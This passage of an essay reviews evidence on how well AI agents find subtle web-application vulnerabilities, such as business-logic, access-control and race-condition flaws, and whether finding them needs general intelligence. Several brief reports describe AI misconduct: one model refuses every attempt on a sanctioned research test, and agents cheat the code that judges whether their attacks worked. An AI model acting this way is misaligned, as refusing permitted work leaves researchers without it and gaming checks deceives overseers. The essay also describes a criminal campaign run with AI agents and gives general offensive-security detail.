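These scores are far below the 90% that GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model than GPT-5.4, reached on CVE-Bench. Together, the six agents found 63 of the 132 flaws. The scores slightly understate the agents' ability, because an agent got no credit for finding a real flaw other than the intended one. In the code-hosting program Gitea, for example, GPT-5.4 reported four real flaws but missed the intended one, which let a collaborator with read-only access see an unpublished release.

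Yang and colleagues read the logs of all 1,353 failed attempts. In 35% of them, the agent never worked out who should be denied access to what. In 24%, it couldn't complete the test. One agent found the code that handled orders in a shop program, then made 106 tool calls with made-up order numbers. It never placed an order, which would have given it a real number to test. Another 22% of failures came from following the wrong lead, and 14% from misjudging a result. In the rest, the agent saw the decisive evidence and didn't use it.

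The causes of failure differed greatly between models. Kimi K2.6 failed mostly because it couldn't carry tests through (56% of its failures). That problem caused only 9% of Claude Opus 4.8's failures, while 59% came from not working out the rule. This suggests that unknown rules become the main obstacle as models get better at long searches. But GPT-5.4 doesn't fit the pattern, because half of its failures came from following the wrong lead.

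More time helped only slightly. The researchers picked ten flaws that no agent had found and allowed an hour and $50 per attempt. Of the 139 attempts that ran, eight succeeded, on three of the ten flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol made four of the successful attempts. GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 of its attempts, so the test did not measure what the strongest model could do.

Restoring the software's name had a much larger effect, raising the success rate on 20 of the flaws from 21% to 41%. Only about 5% of the remaining failures came from the agent not working out the rule. An agent that recognises a program may know what that kind of program is supposed to forbid. But it may also remember old flaws, and it mentioned some in about a quarter of these attempts. A commercial site with private code has no public history of flaws, so 21% is probably the better guide to bounty hunting.

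Some evidence suggests that agents can also find logic flaws. One of the practice sites that Wiz Research and Irregular built had a flaw in its session logic, based on a real one that earned $20,000. Models from 2025 exploited it in 30% to 60% of runs, though they had been told the site had a flaw.

*LogicScan* (2026) describes a system that looks for flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The system infers the rules a contract should follow from the rules that comparable projects enforce. The paper reports a score of 85.2% on a measure that combines the share of flaws found with the share of reports that are correct. A similar system for online shops might learn that most of them exclude gift cards from discounts. But comparing shops may be harder, because their code is usually private, while smart contracts are public and often resemble one another.

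The type of logic flaw matters too. In Yang and colleagues' test, agents found authorisation flaws nine percentage points more often than other flaws, and workflow flaws, which the gift-card trick resembles, about 12 points less often. No agent found any of the flaws that depended on interpreting the context.

### Access control that depends on unwritten roles

A school's software might let anyone with the "teacher" role read pupils' medical notes. A supply teacher who covered a class for one day in March could then still read them in June. The head might think this is a serious flaw or might never have considered it. The software doesn't distinguish supply teachers from permanent staff, so an agent would find no evidence in it of a rule that this access breaks.

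Most access-control flaws aren't like this, because the code usually contains some hint of the rule. If every invoice in a database has a field for the account that owns it, probably only that account should be able to read the invoice. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke et al., 2026) presents a system that uses such hints. One set of agents reads the source code and lists the application's routes, which are the kinds of request it accepts. For each route, another agent states what the route should guarantee, looks for the code that enforces this, and tries to describe a request that would break the guarantee.

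The researchers tested ABSENTIA on 30 access-control flaws in 25 open-source applications. The established code scanners CodeQL and Semgrep found none of them. The researchers also ran a plain agent on the same model as ABSENTIA, and a version of ABSENTIA that went through the routes without stating any guarantees.

| Set-up, all with MiniMax-2.5 | Flaws found, out of 30 | Average reports per flawed application | Share of reports that a second model confirmed |
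|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 3 | 6 | 74% |
| One route at a time | 18 | 119 | 41% |
| One route at a time, with guarantees (ABSENTIA) | 19 | 77 | 51% |

Nearly all the improvement came from making the agents go through every route. Half the applications had at least 220 routes, but the plain agent stopped after an average of 59 of its 200 allowed steps, usually because it declared itself done. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, found 22 of the 27 flaws whose routes were on ABSENTIA's list, compared with 19 for the original model, a difference that could be due to chance. The plain agent therefore missed most of these flaws because of how it searched, and a better scaffold fixed much of the problem.

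False reports are still common. A security reviewer checked a sample of ABSENTIA's reports without seeing the second model's verdicts, and confirmed only 42% of those about authorisation. Someone has to read about 77 reports per application to find the valid ones. The median run cost $44, so the reader's time could easily cost more than the agents.

Semgrep reports a similar gap for IDOR. In a set of 275 reviewed cases, some of them harmless, its own AI-assisted scanner found 59.9% of the known flaws, Anthropic's Claude Security with Mythos found 13.9%, and OpenAI's Codex Security found 11.3%. Semgrep ran the comparison and sells the scanner that did best, so the exact figures deserve caution. But its explanation in *3.5x more true positives* (2026) agrees with Duarte and colleagues' results. Semgrep says that models working alone miss up to 90% of an application's endpoints, the addresses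 that accept requests, and that its product first uses ordinary program analysis to direct the model's search.

The false-positive rate was higher a year earlier. In *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), Semgrep's researchers reviewed the agents' findings in 11 large Python applications. Claude Code, running on Sonnet 4, found 46 real vulnerabilities of various classes, but 86% of its findings were false positives. A companion post, *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?*, reports that agents had more trouble when the authorisation logic was spread over several files or when the framework applied it automatically.

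*BACGUARD* (2026) gives another reason to think that missing facts cause much of the difficulty. It describes a guard that blocks forbidden requests before they reach an application. The guard gets the user's identity from signed login tokens and each record's owner from the links between database tables. Given these facts, a standard policy engine made the same decisions about incoming requests without a language model. The language model helped only when the guard checked responses for leaked data. The guard also works only as well as the rules it reconstructs, so it couldn't protect the school's medical notes.

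All these systems had access to the code or the database structure, except the ones Yang and colleagues tested from outside. A bounty hunter's agent usually has to learn the roles by logging in as each one. Thacker and JD's many access-control findings show that this can work, at least when skilled hunters check the results.

Access-control flaws deserve more study than they get. According to *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, missing-authorisation flaws increased by 56% from 2024 to 2025 and rose from ninth to fourth on a widely used list of dangerous software weaknesses. Yet a survey, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), lists testing access control and authentication among the less common uses of security agents in research.

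### Chains across several systems

A theatre has three websites. Its newsletter site reveals which email addresses belong to staff. Its volunteer rota lets people register with any address without proving it is theirs. Its ticket system trusts whatever address the rota passes on. Each weakness is minor, but together they let a stranger log in to the ticket system as the box-office manager.

To chain two weaknesses, an agent has to notice that one supplies what the other needs, perhaps hours later and on a different site. Yang and colleagues describe agents failing to do this within a single login system, where a flaw let someone act as a user whose account an administrator had disabled. The agents came across both the disabled account and the feature that caused the flaw, but they did not connect the two in any of the 12 attempts.

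Pedhapati argues in *One-Click UXSS in Perplexity Comet* that agents can find most of the individual steps in a famous attack on iPhones, but could not work out where to start if told only to hack the phone's messaging app. His company, Hacktron, sells AI agents alongside human expertise. He wrote the post in the time of GPT-5, when, he says, models could hardly work for hours at a time.

That limit no longer holds. In October 2026, Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* described a criminal whose agents had attacked more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies. The hacker's instructions were shorter than 100 Chinese characters, and a successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. In one case, the agents found nothing in a big company's main application, so they searched records for related systems and found a control panel. After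 hours of trial and error, they reported making its server run their commands. The security researcher Snorre Fagerland discovered the campaign, and Reuters reviewed the hacker's records to identify the victims.

The campaign shows that agents can sustain a long search and move from one system to another without a person choosing each step. The agents Wiz Research and Irregular tested in 2025 failed to do this when they never looked for a password outside the company's website. The campaign doesn't show what share of chains agents find on a given site, because it compromised about one site in twelve and the hacker could ignore the rest.

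The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* reports the security vendor Codewall's claim that its agent combined four flaws in a recruiting platform within an hour and took over a company's account. The flaws included a login service still in test mode and a missing role check. Nobody has independently verified the details.

Test scores are little evidence of how well agents find chains of flaws. For example, none of the 30 flaws in Duarte and colleagues' test needed two routes. ABSENTIA did propose 42 combinations of its own, and a second model confirmed about half of the 13 it checked. Agents miss chains mainly because the search is long, and this is the obstacle that newer models seem to have reduced most.

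### Timing and hidden state

An agent that waits for each reply before sending the next request will never see a bug that appears only when two requests arrive together. For example, if a gym class has one place left and a member presses "book" on two phones at the same moment, a site with this bug accepts both bookings and overfills the class.

A failed attempt is also weak evidence that the flaw is absent. If the two requests collide in the right way only once in 20 tries on average, an agent has a 64% chance of seeing the flaw in 20 tries and a 95% chance in 60. Software can easily repeat the requests, so the agent's job is to pick the right pair and notice that the result broke a rule.

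Nobody appears to have published a test of agents on race conditions in web applications. The nearest evidence concerns request smuggling, which depends on hidden state in the connection between two servers. In *Can AI do novel security research?* (2026), James Kettle, PortSwigger's director of research, describes a system that detects it automatically. The system sends an ordinary request that always gets the same reply, then sends an experimental request over a separate connection and checks whether the reply to the ordinary request changes. A change reveals that one visitor's request has affected another's, even if nobody has seen that particular fault before.

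Kettle ran this test with ordinary code rather than agents and found about 700 vulnerable sites among 30,000 whose owners permitted testing. When he asked agents to turn the faults into complete attacks, even the best models made the mistakes of poorly trained beginners. They kept mistaking a normal way of sending several requests over one connection for a vulnerability, and better prompts didn't help. Kettle eventually had fixed code decide whether an attack had worked. The agents found ways to cheat that code, but after he closed the gaps the system produced no false positives.

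Agents can also damage the state they need. In Yang and colleagues' test, one agent deleted the workspace its attack depended on, and every later request to that workspace failed.

For limits such as one place per member, the rule is usually obvious, so agents would miss these flaws mainly because the searches are long and because they misunderstand the replies. Good tools could solve much of this without a better model, but for race conditions this is an untested guess.

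### Flaws behind identity checks, payments and physical steps

Suppose a car-sharing app has a flaw that lets members unlock the same car again for free after ending a trip. To find it, a tester would need a driving licence, a bank card and access to one of the company's cars, because new members must upload a licence, take a live photograph and pay a deposit before they can drive.

A more intelligent model still wouldn't have any of these. A person without a driving licence couldn't find the flaw either, and neither could most bounty hunters abroad. Such features have probably had fewer testers than a public search box, so they may contain more undiscovered flaws, but nobody has measured this.

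The best evidence that lack of access stops agents is the trouble Thacker and JD's system had logging in. Tests provide almost no evidence about this problem because researchers usually remove it. Yang and colleagues, for example, gave their agents working accounts and prepared data. They also had to leave out seven of their 154 candidate flaws because the software needed licensed or proprietary features that they couldn't get.

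The flaws in these features may be ordinary once somebody provides access, like the missing checks that Thacker and JD found at a bank. A company that wants agents to test its car-sharing app can supply a test member, a fake card and a simulated car. Outsiders on a bounty programme have to rely on what the owner provides or on a person who can lawfully complete the checks required for access.

So missing access is the main reason here, and the obstacle could disappear for a company's own agents while remaining for everyone else's.

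### New attack techniques

The agents discussed so far mostly apply attacks that people have already described. Request smuggling, for example, exploits a disagreement between two servers about where a request ends. Before anyone had described it, a tester could have examined a site's two servers for weeks without thinking to check whether they agreed. Thacker's 2023 forecast made an exception for new attacks, and Kettle's research is the most direct test of that exception so far.

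In a small first experiment, Kettle asked the best OpenAI and Anthropic models of the time how to detect from outside whether the first of two servers alters a request. He had invented a way to do this but had never published it, so the models could not have seen it. None came up with his method. When he narrowed the question and ruled out an obvious answer, they succeeded 5% of the time. He then added a hint, an older technique that had inspired him, and the rate fell back to zero because the models focused on the wrong part of it. When he repeated the experiment shortly before publication with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, the same hint raised the rate to 30%.

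This is a demanding test, but the hint came from someone who knew the answer. A researcher starting a real project doesn't know which old idea will lead to the new one.

Kettle's larger system, the HTTP Terminator, works around this problem by trying many hints. It split 138 technical standards for the web and email into about 15,000 fragments of one to three sentences. A model read each fragment and proposed requests that might confuse a server, producing 30,000 different ideas. The system then tried them on the live sites.

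Asking a model directly for new techniques had mostly produced old ones, some of which looked copied from Kettle's own papers. The small fragments worked better. One came from a sentence about how browsers should read a certain kind of reply. Kettle says he would never have paid much attention to that sentence, but the model applied the idea to requests. The exact form it proposed didn't work anywhere, but more than 200 sites mishandled a simpler version. The discovery therefore depended on testing variations as well as on the model's idea.

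Whether this counts as invention depends on how new a technique has to be. The system found new ways to trigger request smuggling, a known class of attack that Kettle had already studied for four years. These findings are useful and would count as original research if a person had made them.

Kettle also reports a new class of vulnerability, which he calls Shared-Parser Confusion. But according to PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), that came after he had rejoined the process at the stage where each discovery suggests what to try next. The fully automatic version found new triggers, but the new class needed an expert. Kettle says some other discoveries were "beyond AI's reach entirely". PentesterLab (2026) likewise sees the work as a case for AI as a research partner rather than a replacement.

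Kettle both designed the system and judged what was new. His knowledge of the subject makes him one of the people most likely to recognise an old technique in a new form. But his employer has an interest in the result, because a few days before his August talk it launched Burp AT, a product that lets human testers delegate work to agents.

Burp AT could also bring new techniques to agents quickly. Help Net Security's *PortSwigger introduces Burp AT for agentic AI security testing* (2026) reports that PortSwigger plans to turn its researchers' techniques into instructions that agents can follow.

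### The classes compared

The last column gives the confidence that current agents, working alone from outside, still miss most bugs of each kind.

| Class | Main reasons | Current evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business logic flaws | Unknown rule, then long search | The best agent found 20% from outside and 27% with source code in Yang and colleagues' test; no result for the strongest model | Fairly high |
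| Access control, where the code implies the rule | Long search | Duarte and colleagues raised the number found from 3 to 19 of 30, with source code and many false reports | Low to moderate |
| Access control that depends on unwritten roles | Unknown rule | Little direct evidence; the systems that work rely on rules they can reconstruct | Fairly high |
| Chains across several systems | Long search | Many failures in tests, but Reuters describes successful searches of about 23 hours | Low |
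| Race conditions and hidden state | Long search | No published test on web race conditions; Kettle detected request smuggling at scale with ordinary code | Low |
| Flaws behind identity checks, payments or physical steps | Missing access | Tests nearly always supply the access; Thacker and JD found logins to be their largest expense | High, unless someone provides access |
| New variants of known attacks | Unknown technique | Kettle's system found them automatically, in one field | Low to moderate |
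| New classes of attack | Unknown technique | Kettle found one with the system's help, not automatically | Moderate to high |

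## Whether the remaining bugs need near-general capability

People who think the hard tail needs near-general capability are mostly thinking of bugs such as the gift-card trick, which a tester can find only by understanding what the shop is trying to do. Set out in premises, their argument probably runs like this:

1. The hard tail consists largely of bugs that a tester finds by inferring what people meant an application to do.
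2. That inference draws on open-ended knowledge of businesses and people.
3. Known attack patterns and more searching can't replace it.
4. So only a system with near-general capability will clear the tail.

The argument could be right even if agents soon find most of what people report, because it concerns only the bugs left over.

### What "AGI-complete" means

In short, the argument is that the hard tail of bugs is "AGI-complete", meaning that any system able to find them all could also do nearly any other intellectual task. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and the phrase is modeled on "NP-complete", a term from complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require.

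NP is the set of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. For example, can a school fit its exams into ten time slots so that no pupil has two at once? Making the timetable may be hard, but checking a finished one is easy. Problem A reduces to problem B if there is a quick way, f, to translate every case x of A into a case of B with the same answer:

x has a solution ⇔ f(x) has a solution.

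The exam problem reduces to a problem about colouring dots. Each dot is an exam, each colour is a time slot, and a line joins two dots if some pupil takes both exams. The question is whether ten colours are enough to colour the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour. This colouring problem is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. A fast method for it would therefore give a fast method for everything in NP.

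To show that the hard tail is AGI-complete in this sense, someone would have to translate every intellectual task, such as drafting a will or planning a hospital, into a web application whose bug an agent can find only by doing that task. Nobody has done this, and there is no agreed list of the tasks. A contrived case, such as a site that makes anyone an administrator if they submit a proof of a famous unproved conjecture, wouldn't show that the bugs in ordinary shopping and banking sites are hard.

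Calling the remaining bugs "AGI-complete" is only a guess that finding the ordinary ones is about as hard as anything people do. Even an actual reduction would not prove this, because it would only show how hard the hardest cases are. Exam timetabling, for example, is NP-complete, yet schools produce timetables every year.

### Valentine's three hard parts

Some of the best early support for that guess came from Dean Valentine, who had a commercial interest in the opposite being true. In June 2024 he and three friends started working on ZeroPath, a company whose AI software was meant to take over part of the work of human penetration testers. In *On Recent AI Model Progress* (March 2025), Valentine named three things that made this hard. The software has to navigate a codebase too large for its context, infer the application's security model, and understand the code well enough to see where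 it breaks that model. He thought public tests measured none of these, because they used isolated blocks of code or applications of under 1,000 lines.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet greatly improved ZeroPath's results in the company's first months. But Valentine reported that, apart from small gains from two later versions of Claude, no new model since August 2024 had significantly improved the company's internal test results or its developers' ability to find new bugs. The scanner had improved a lot in that time, but only through ordinary engineering. Most of the other start-up founders he asked had the same experience.

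Valentine also called vulnerability hunting a good litmus test of how well models generalise beyond narrow software tasks. This is a weaker claim than calling it AGI-complete, because a skill can be a sign of general ability without requiring it. Grip strength, for example, is a fair sign of a patient's general health, but someone can train their grip without getting much healthier.

Even then, there were reasons to be cautious about Valentine's report. ZeroPath's internal test had begun to saturate with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it had little room to show later gains. Valentine also considered that ZeroPath's design might be at fault, though the other founders had built different products.

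The report was soon out of date. *A flood of useful security reports* (Alden, 2026) contrasts Google's experiments in 2024, when models needed a lot of help even on small problems, with Anthropic's claim in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Linux kernel with far less help. Carlini said on Security Cryptography Whatever, a podcast that Ptacek co-hosts, that people could already get models to find bugs if they tried hard, and now they didn't have to try very hard. *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports the security company Forescout's finding that 55% of models failed basic vulnerability research in 2025 and none did in 2026.

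Models have clearly become better at finding their way around large codebases. *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026) reports that HackenProof, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, credits Opus 4.6 with working through larger codebases and staying on task for longer. There is less evidence that models have become good at inferring a security model. In March 2026, OpenAI promised in *Codex Security now in research preview* that its tool would build "deep context" about a project to find complex flaws. In a comparison run by Semgrep, a competitor, the tool found only about a ninth of the known IDORs.

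Valentine has apparently changed his mind about new models. In the online discussion of his essay, a reader asked whether his experience had changed since the release of Claude Opus 4.5. Someone, almost certainly Valentine, replied that it was completely different and that the vulnerabilities his company was finding with the latest Codex models were astonishing.

His company's publications are more mixed. In July 2025, four months after the essay, ZeroPath announced that AI could now find authorisation bugs at scale, which would require inferring at least part of a security model. But when ZeroPath tested Opus 4.6 in April 2026 on 435 C functions with known vulnerabilities, the model found at most 28.5% of them and produced many false positives. ZeroPath sells a scanner built around such models, so it has a commercial interest in both results.

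In July 2026, Valentine's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (ZeroPath, 2026) presented a test that he hopes every model will fail. An agent gets the current source code of important software, with no hints and no internet access, and scores only if it finds a new flaw that lets it run its own commands. Valentine reports that every model scored zero in the first run, which took place before GPT-6 Astra was released. The test's makers presumably thought a model might soon pass it, or they would have had little reason to build it. This doesn't show whether Valentine still thinks that inferring a security model is a hard part of finding vulnerabilities.

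### Bugs that are expensive or locked away

The argument's first premise is that finding most of the remaining bugs requires inferring what people intended. Kara Sprague of HackerOne told Help Net Security that AI is less reliable when a weakness depends on how a business operates, such as a refund process that someone can abuse or an approval they can bypass. In HackerOne's survey, 72% of researchers named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. But 68% also said that AI had pushed them towards more complex bugs with higher bounties. Researchers would look for business logic flaws if they expected less competition for them, so the growth doesn't prove that agents can't find them.

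Some bugs are in the tail because agents lack access to them, as with the car-sharing app, and others only because they cost too much to find. Suppose an agent finds a certain flaw once in every 100 runs and each run costs $40, so that finding it costs $4,000 on average. If the bounty is $950, HackerOne's median for a medium-severity flaw at an internet company, the search loses money. If the price of running the model then falls by 80%, finding the flaw costs $800, and it leaves the tail even though the model is no more intelligent than before.

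Finding other bugs requires a fact that the agent doesn't have. The security company Theori had AI coding agents build 28 applications and then scanned them with its own testing platform. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) reports that the most common problems, 21% of findings, let a visitor overload the service or run up a huge bill. Theori's technology chief, Andrew Wesie, said models struggle with these because they require an understanding of the whole system, such as how many requests a second it should handle. He added that this number is often not in the code. Even an expert human tester would have to ask the application's owner for it, and the owner could supply it in one line.

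Theori's results also suggest that size alone makes some bugs hard. IDOR made up 11% of findings in the small applications and 28% in a large publishing system that the agents had rewritten from older code. Checking who owns one record is easy, but the same rule has to hold at hundreds of endpoints, and a few gaps remain each time. Finding them takes repeated checking more than an understanding of the business.

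Nobody has measured how many of the remaining bugs can be found only by understanding what the software was intended to do. The nearest evidence is from Yang and colleagues, who examined failed attempts and found that the most common cause was not working out the rule. But their test contained only business logic flaws and supplied working accounts, so it left out most of the bugs that are hard for other reasons. A large share of the remaining bugs probably do require understanding intentions, and that share may grow as searching gets cheaper.

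### What models already know about businesses

The argument's second premise is right that guessing what a shop intends can take a lot of miscellaneous knowledge, as the gift-card trick shows. But retailers, fraud investigators and bargain hunters have written about discounts and refunds for decades, and models have been trained on a lot of that writing.

Models can also use some of this knowledge, which is probably part of why they did better when Yang and colleagues let them see which program they were testing.

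A model can't have read how one particular shop differs from the rest, such as whether it discounts gift cards every January to bring in new customers. Near-general capability wouldn't supply that information either, so the agent would have to ask the shop. The difficulty is in noticing that the question is worth asking, since sending it to a bounty programme is easy.

Models also sometimes fail to use what they have been told. Valentine's customers had thousands of security alerts and wanted to hear only about flaws in live services, preferably ones reachable from the internet. He wrote this into the instructions, but nearly every public model still reported harmless code as dangerous. He thought training had taught the models to sound clever in conversation, and that pointing out a possible problem sounds cleverer than saying the code looks fine. If so, better training might correct the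 habit without making the models more knowledgeable. Mythos made a similar mistake a year later, when it read curl's code correctly but misjudged the guarantees curl provides to its users.

### Ptacek's case for patterns and search

Thomas Ptacek thinks patterns and search are enough, at least for most vulnerability research. In a February 2026 comment quoted by Willison (2026), he suggested that vulnerability research might be the software problem best suited to language models. He explained his reasons more fully in the essay he published soon afterwards.

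According to Ptacek, a bug hunter matches code against known classes of bug, then works out whether an attacker can reach and exploit the faulty code. He argues that models are good at both tasks because they were trained on the documented bug classes and vast amounts of source code. Attack results are also easy to test, and agents don't get bored.

Ptacek also explains why bugs can look harder than they are. Researchers who attacked browsers had to learn how font software arranges its data in memory, because fonts gave them the control they needed. He estimates that researchers spend 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on enormous puzzles like this. If he is right, many bugs have survived because few experts had time to learn dull subjects that an agent does have time to learn.

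Ptacek also gives a web example. About a dozen years ago, somebody combined three obscure facts about Rails, a popular framework for building websites, into an attack that let strangers run commands on a great many sites. He thinks a current model already has all the obscure facts it needs to find such attacks, and that somebody only has to ask it whether an anonymous visitor can run code. The Rails attack can't test this, because models' training data now includes descriptions of it.

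A researcher whom Ptacek calls the smartest he knows agreed that agents will produce working attacks on practically everything, but expected them to be variations on well-documented themes. Many techniques have never been written down, and it isn't clear that agents can reinvent them. Ptacek accepts that this leaves some room for people at the very top of the field. He answers that most of the work isn't new science, and that in his 15 years as a professional, the findings with the most impact tended to be the boring ones.

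But all of his examples end in an outcome that is wrong in every application, such as a stranger running commands on the server. An agent can recognize that outcome without knowing what the business does. Returning a coat is usually fine, so an agent would need to know the shop's rules to tell when a return exploits a bug.

An experiment on cryptocurrency software comes closer to testing business-logic bugs. Researchers at a16z, an investment firm, collected 20 past attacks that manipulated a price through transactions the software allowed. MPost's *When AI Agent Finds The Bug But Can't Break The System* reports that an agent on GPT-5.4 at first produced a profitable attack in ten of the 20 cases, but it had found records of the real attacks and copied them. When the researchers blocked those records, it succeeded in two cases, or 10%. They then gave it written procedures for recognising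 and carrying out such attacks, and its success rate rose to 70%.

This is good evidence that written patterns can make up for a lot of missing economic insight. However, the researchers derived the procedures from the same 20 attacks, which weakens the evidence. The agent had identified the vulnerability in every case where it failed, so the procedures mainly helped it turn a known weakness into a profit rather than spot that a rule was missing.

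### Twelve steps and eight attempts

More search can make up for an unreliable agent to a surprising degree. Suppose a bug takes twelve steps to find and exploit, and an agent gets each step right 90% of the time. It completes all twelve with probability

0.9¹² ≈ 0.28.

If it makes eight independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.28)⁸ ≈ 0.93.

A single attempt at the whole sequence fails nearly three times in four, but with repeated attempts the agent succeeds more than nine times in ten. It does almost as well if it can check each step and retry a failed one once. Each step then succeeds 99% of the time and the whole sequence 89% of the time, and the agent takes about 13 steps instead of as many as 96.

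The sum depends on two assumptions, and both can easily be false.

| Assumption | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts are independent and success is obvious | 28% | 93% |
| The model never thinks of 60% of the bugs | 28% | 40% |
| Attempts are independent, but nobody can tell which report is right | 28% | 28% |

In the middle row, the model can't find 60% of the bugs. It finds each of the others about 71% of the time, so its average on one attempt is still 28%. Eight attempts find nearly all of the 40% it can find, but more attempts would not find any of the remaining 60%.

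Real agents seem to have large blind spots. In Fan and colleagues' test, the plain agent on Kimi-K2.5 exploited 20% of the flaws in 16 attempts without descriptions of them. That was at most about four points more than in one attempt, so one attempt exploited at least about 16%. At that rate, 16 attempts would have exploited about 94% if all the flaws had been equally hard and the attempts independent.

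A longer search doesn't necessarily help either. PentesterLab describes a trial in which the hacking agent Strix ran for almost 12 hours on phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses, and missed a flaw that nobody had yet published. One run isn't enough to tell whether Strix consistently misses this flaw or missed it by chance.

Using several different models might help more. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable*, an opinion piece that draws on a bounty platform's own data, argues that a hundred runs of a model give "variations of one kind". Sprague, who also sells access to human hunters, doubts that adding models brings much variety when their training data are similar. But the six agents in Yang and colleagues' test together found 63 flaws, while the best single agent found 35 with the source code. Some of that difference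 arises because the total counts two attempts by each agent, but the models evidently didn't all miss the same flaws.

People can also supply varied directions for models to explore. According to PentesterLab, researchers at the security company elttam found models much more useful for exploring a direction a person had chosen than for finding subtle bugs on their own. The researchers were looking for ways to run commands through Flowise, a tool for building AI applications.

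The last row of the table shows the most serious problem for business logic flaws. Suppose each of the eight attempts ends in a confident report, whether or not it is right. The chance that at least one report is correct is 93%, but a report picked at random is correct only 28% of the time. An oracle could identify the correct reports, but only if it had the business rule that the flaw breaks. An agent that doesn't know whether the shop minds selling gift cards at a discount can find the gift-card trick in its first attempt and discard it as normal behaviour.

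So search can replace a great deal of insight when the forbidden outcome is obvious or stated, even if the bug is subtle. The argument's third premise is much more plausible when nobody has stated the rule.

### Clearing the tail without general ability

Even if the first three premises were entirely true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. They imply that a system needs to be good at inferring intentions, but a system could learn to do that for web applications and remain poor at running a laboratory or a building site. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion largely by searching through positions very fast.

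Better software around a model can also bring bugs within reach. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the security engineer Niels Provos describes a workflow he used with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, a model with freely available weights. He reproduced discoveries that had seemed to require the most advanced models, and found new vulnerabilities in widely used software. The new vulnerabilities are stronger evidence, because reproducing a published discovery is easier than making it. They are flaws in foundational software rather than in the rules of a business, but they show that a bug can come within reach without a more general model.

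The best argument that the remaining bugs need near-general capability is that they are as varied as the businesses that have them. A system that could find them all would have to understand freight contracts, hospital rotas and theatre tickets, and an ability that broad begins to look general. Developers could instead build a separate set of rules for each industry, but then people would be supplying the understanding. The argument is therefore most plausible for an agent that works alone, from outside, on any business, and much less plausible for a company's own agents, because the company can tell them its rules.

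### A tail that always looks hard

The remaining bugs are by definition the ones agents currently miss, so they will look hard at any date. Suppose an application has 1,000 bugs, and agents find the easiest 400 in one year, the easiest 700 the next year and the easiest 900 the year after. Each year, someone who studies the missed bugs will notice that they are subtler than the ones agents found, and may conclude that finding them requires a different kind of intelligence. In the first year, that person would be wrong about at least 500 of the 600 missed bugs.

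Agents already seem to have become much better at exploiting web flaws. In 2024, HPTSA failed to exploit eight of its 14 flaws in five attempts at each. Two years later, a single OpenAI model exploited about 90% of a set that looked harder.

This selection effect can also distort comparisons between tools. In 2025 a researcher used ZeroPath's scanner to report bugs in curl, which led to nearly 170 fixes. When Mythos later found only one vulnerability in curl, ZeroPath claimed to have outperformed it and concluded that the software around a model matters more than the model. But Mythos searched the code after those fixes had removed many of the bugs that AI finds easily. The 22 vulnerabilities awaiting fixes in October suggest that curl still had quite a few flaws when Mythos searched it, although some of those may have been in newer code.

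A defender of the argument can avoid the selection effect by choosing a list of bugs in advance. They could collect, say, 200 bugs that agents missed in October 2026, record why agents missed each one, and keep the list private so that later models can't read the answers. If agents in 2028 find most of the bugs that depended on intentions but still do badly at other long intellectual tasks, the argument is wrong. If their scores on the list rise only as fast as their general ability, the argument gains support, though a shared cause such as better training could produce the same pattern.

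Such a test would also need to rerun the old agents. An agent that finds a flaw 28% of the time will usually miss it in a single attempt, so the flaw will go on the list. The same agent would then find 28% of such flaws on its second try, which might look like progress. This may explain some of the extra flaws that agents found in Yang and colleagues' longer runs.

Their 132 flaws are the closest thing to a suitable list, but they are public, so future models may have been trained on descriptions of them. CatastropheBench avoids that problem by requiring agents to find new flaws in current software. But nobody knows how many such flaws exist, so we can't tell from a score of zero what share the agents missed. The benchmark also tests only for attacks that run commands, which any server's owner would recognise as wrong.

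### Whether subtle bugs stay hidden

Bruce Schneier leaves open whether AI will find the subtle flaws once it has cleared away the obvious ones. According to Schneier on Security, the outcome also depends on how many vulnerabilities there are, how easy they are to find, and how well attackers coordinate.

Current AI may be able to find bugs that have gone unnoticed for decades. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the developers of an AI system that found twelve flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They report that three of the flaws had been there since 1998–2000, despite two decades of expert audits and millions of hours of automated testing. But OpenSSL's code is public and it implements published standards, so the system had far more to compare it with than an outsider has when testing an online shop whose code is private.

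Schneier expects that attackers who run out of ordinary flaws will look for loopholes, which he describes as behavior that a system technically allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. That is close to the definition of a business logic flaw. He doesn't claim that AI will be unable to find loopholes. He also expects hard-to-find vulnerabilities to become more valuable, which would justify more expensive searches and leave fewer bugs hidden only because they cost too much to find.

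The easy flaws may not run out soon, though. Theori's scans of its 28 new applications produced 8,827 detections. After the company removed duplicates and confirmed the rest with working attacks, 434 flaws remained, about 15 per application.
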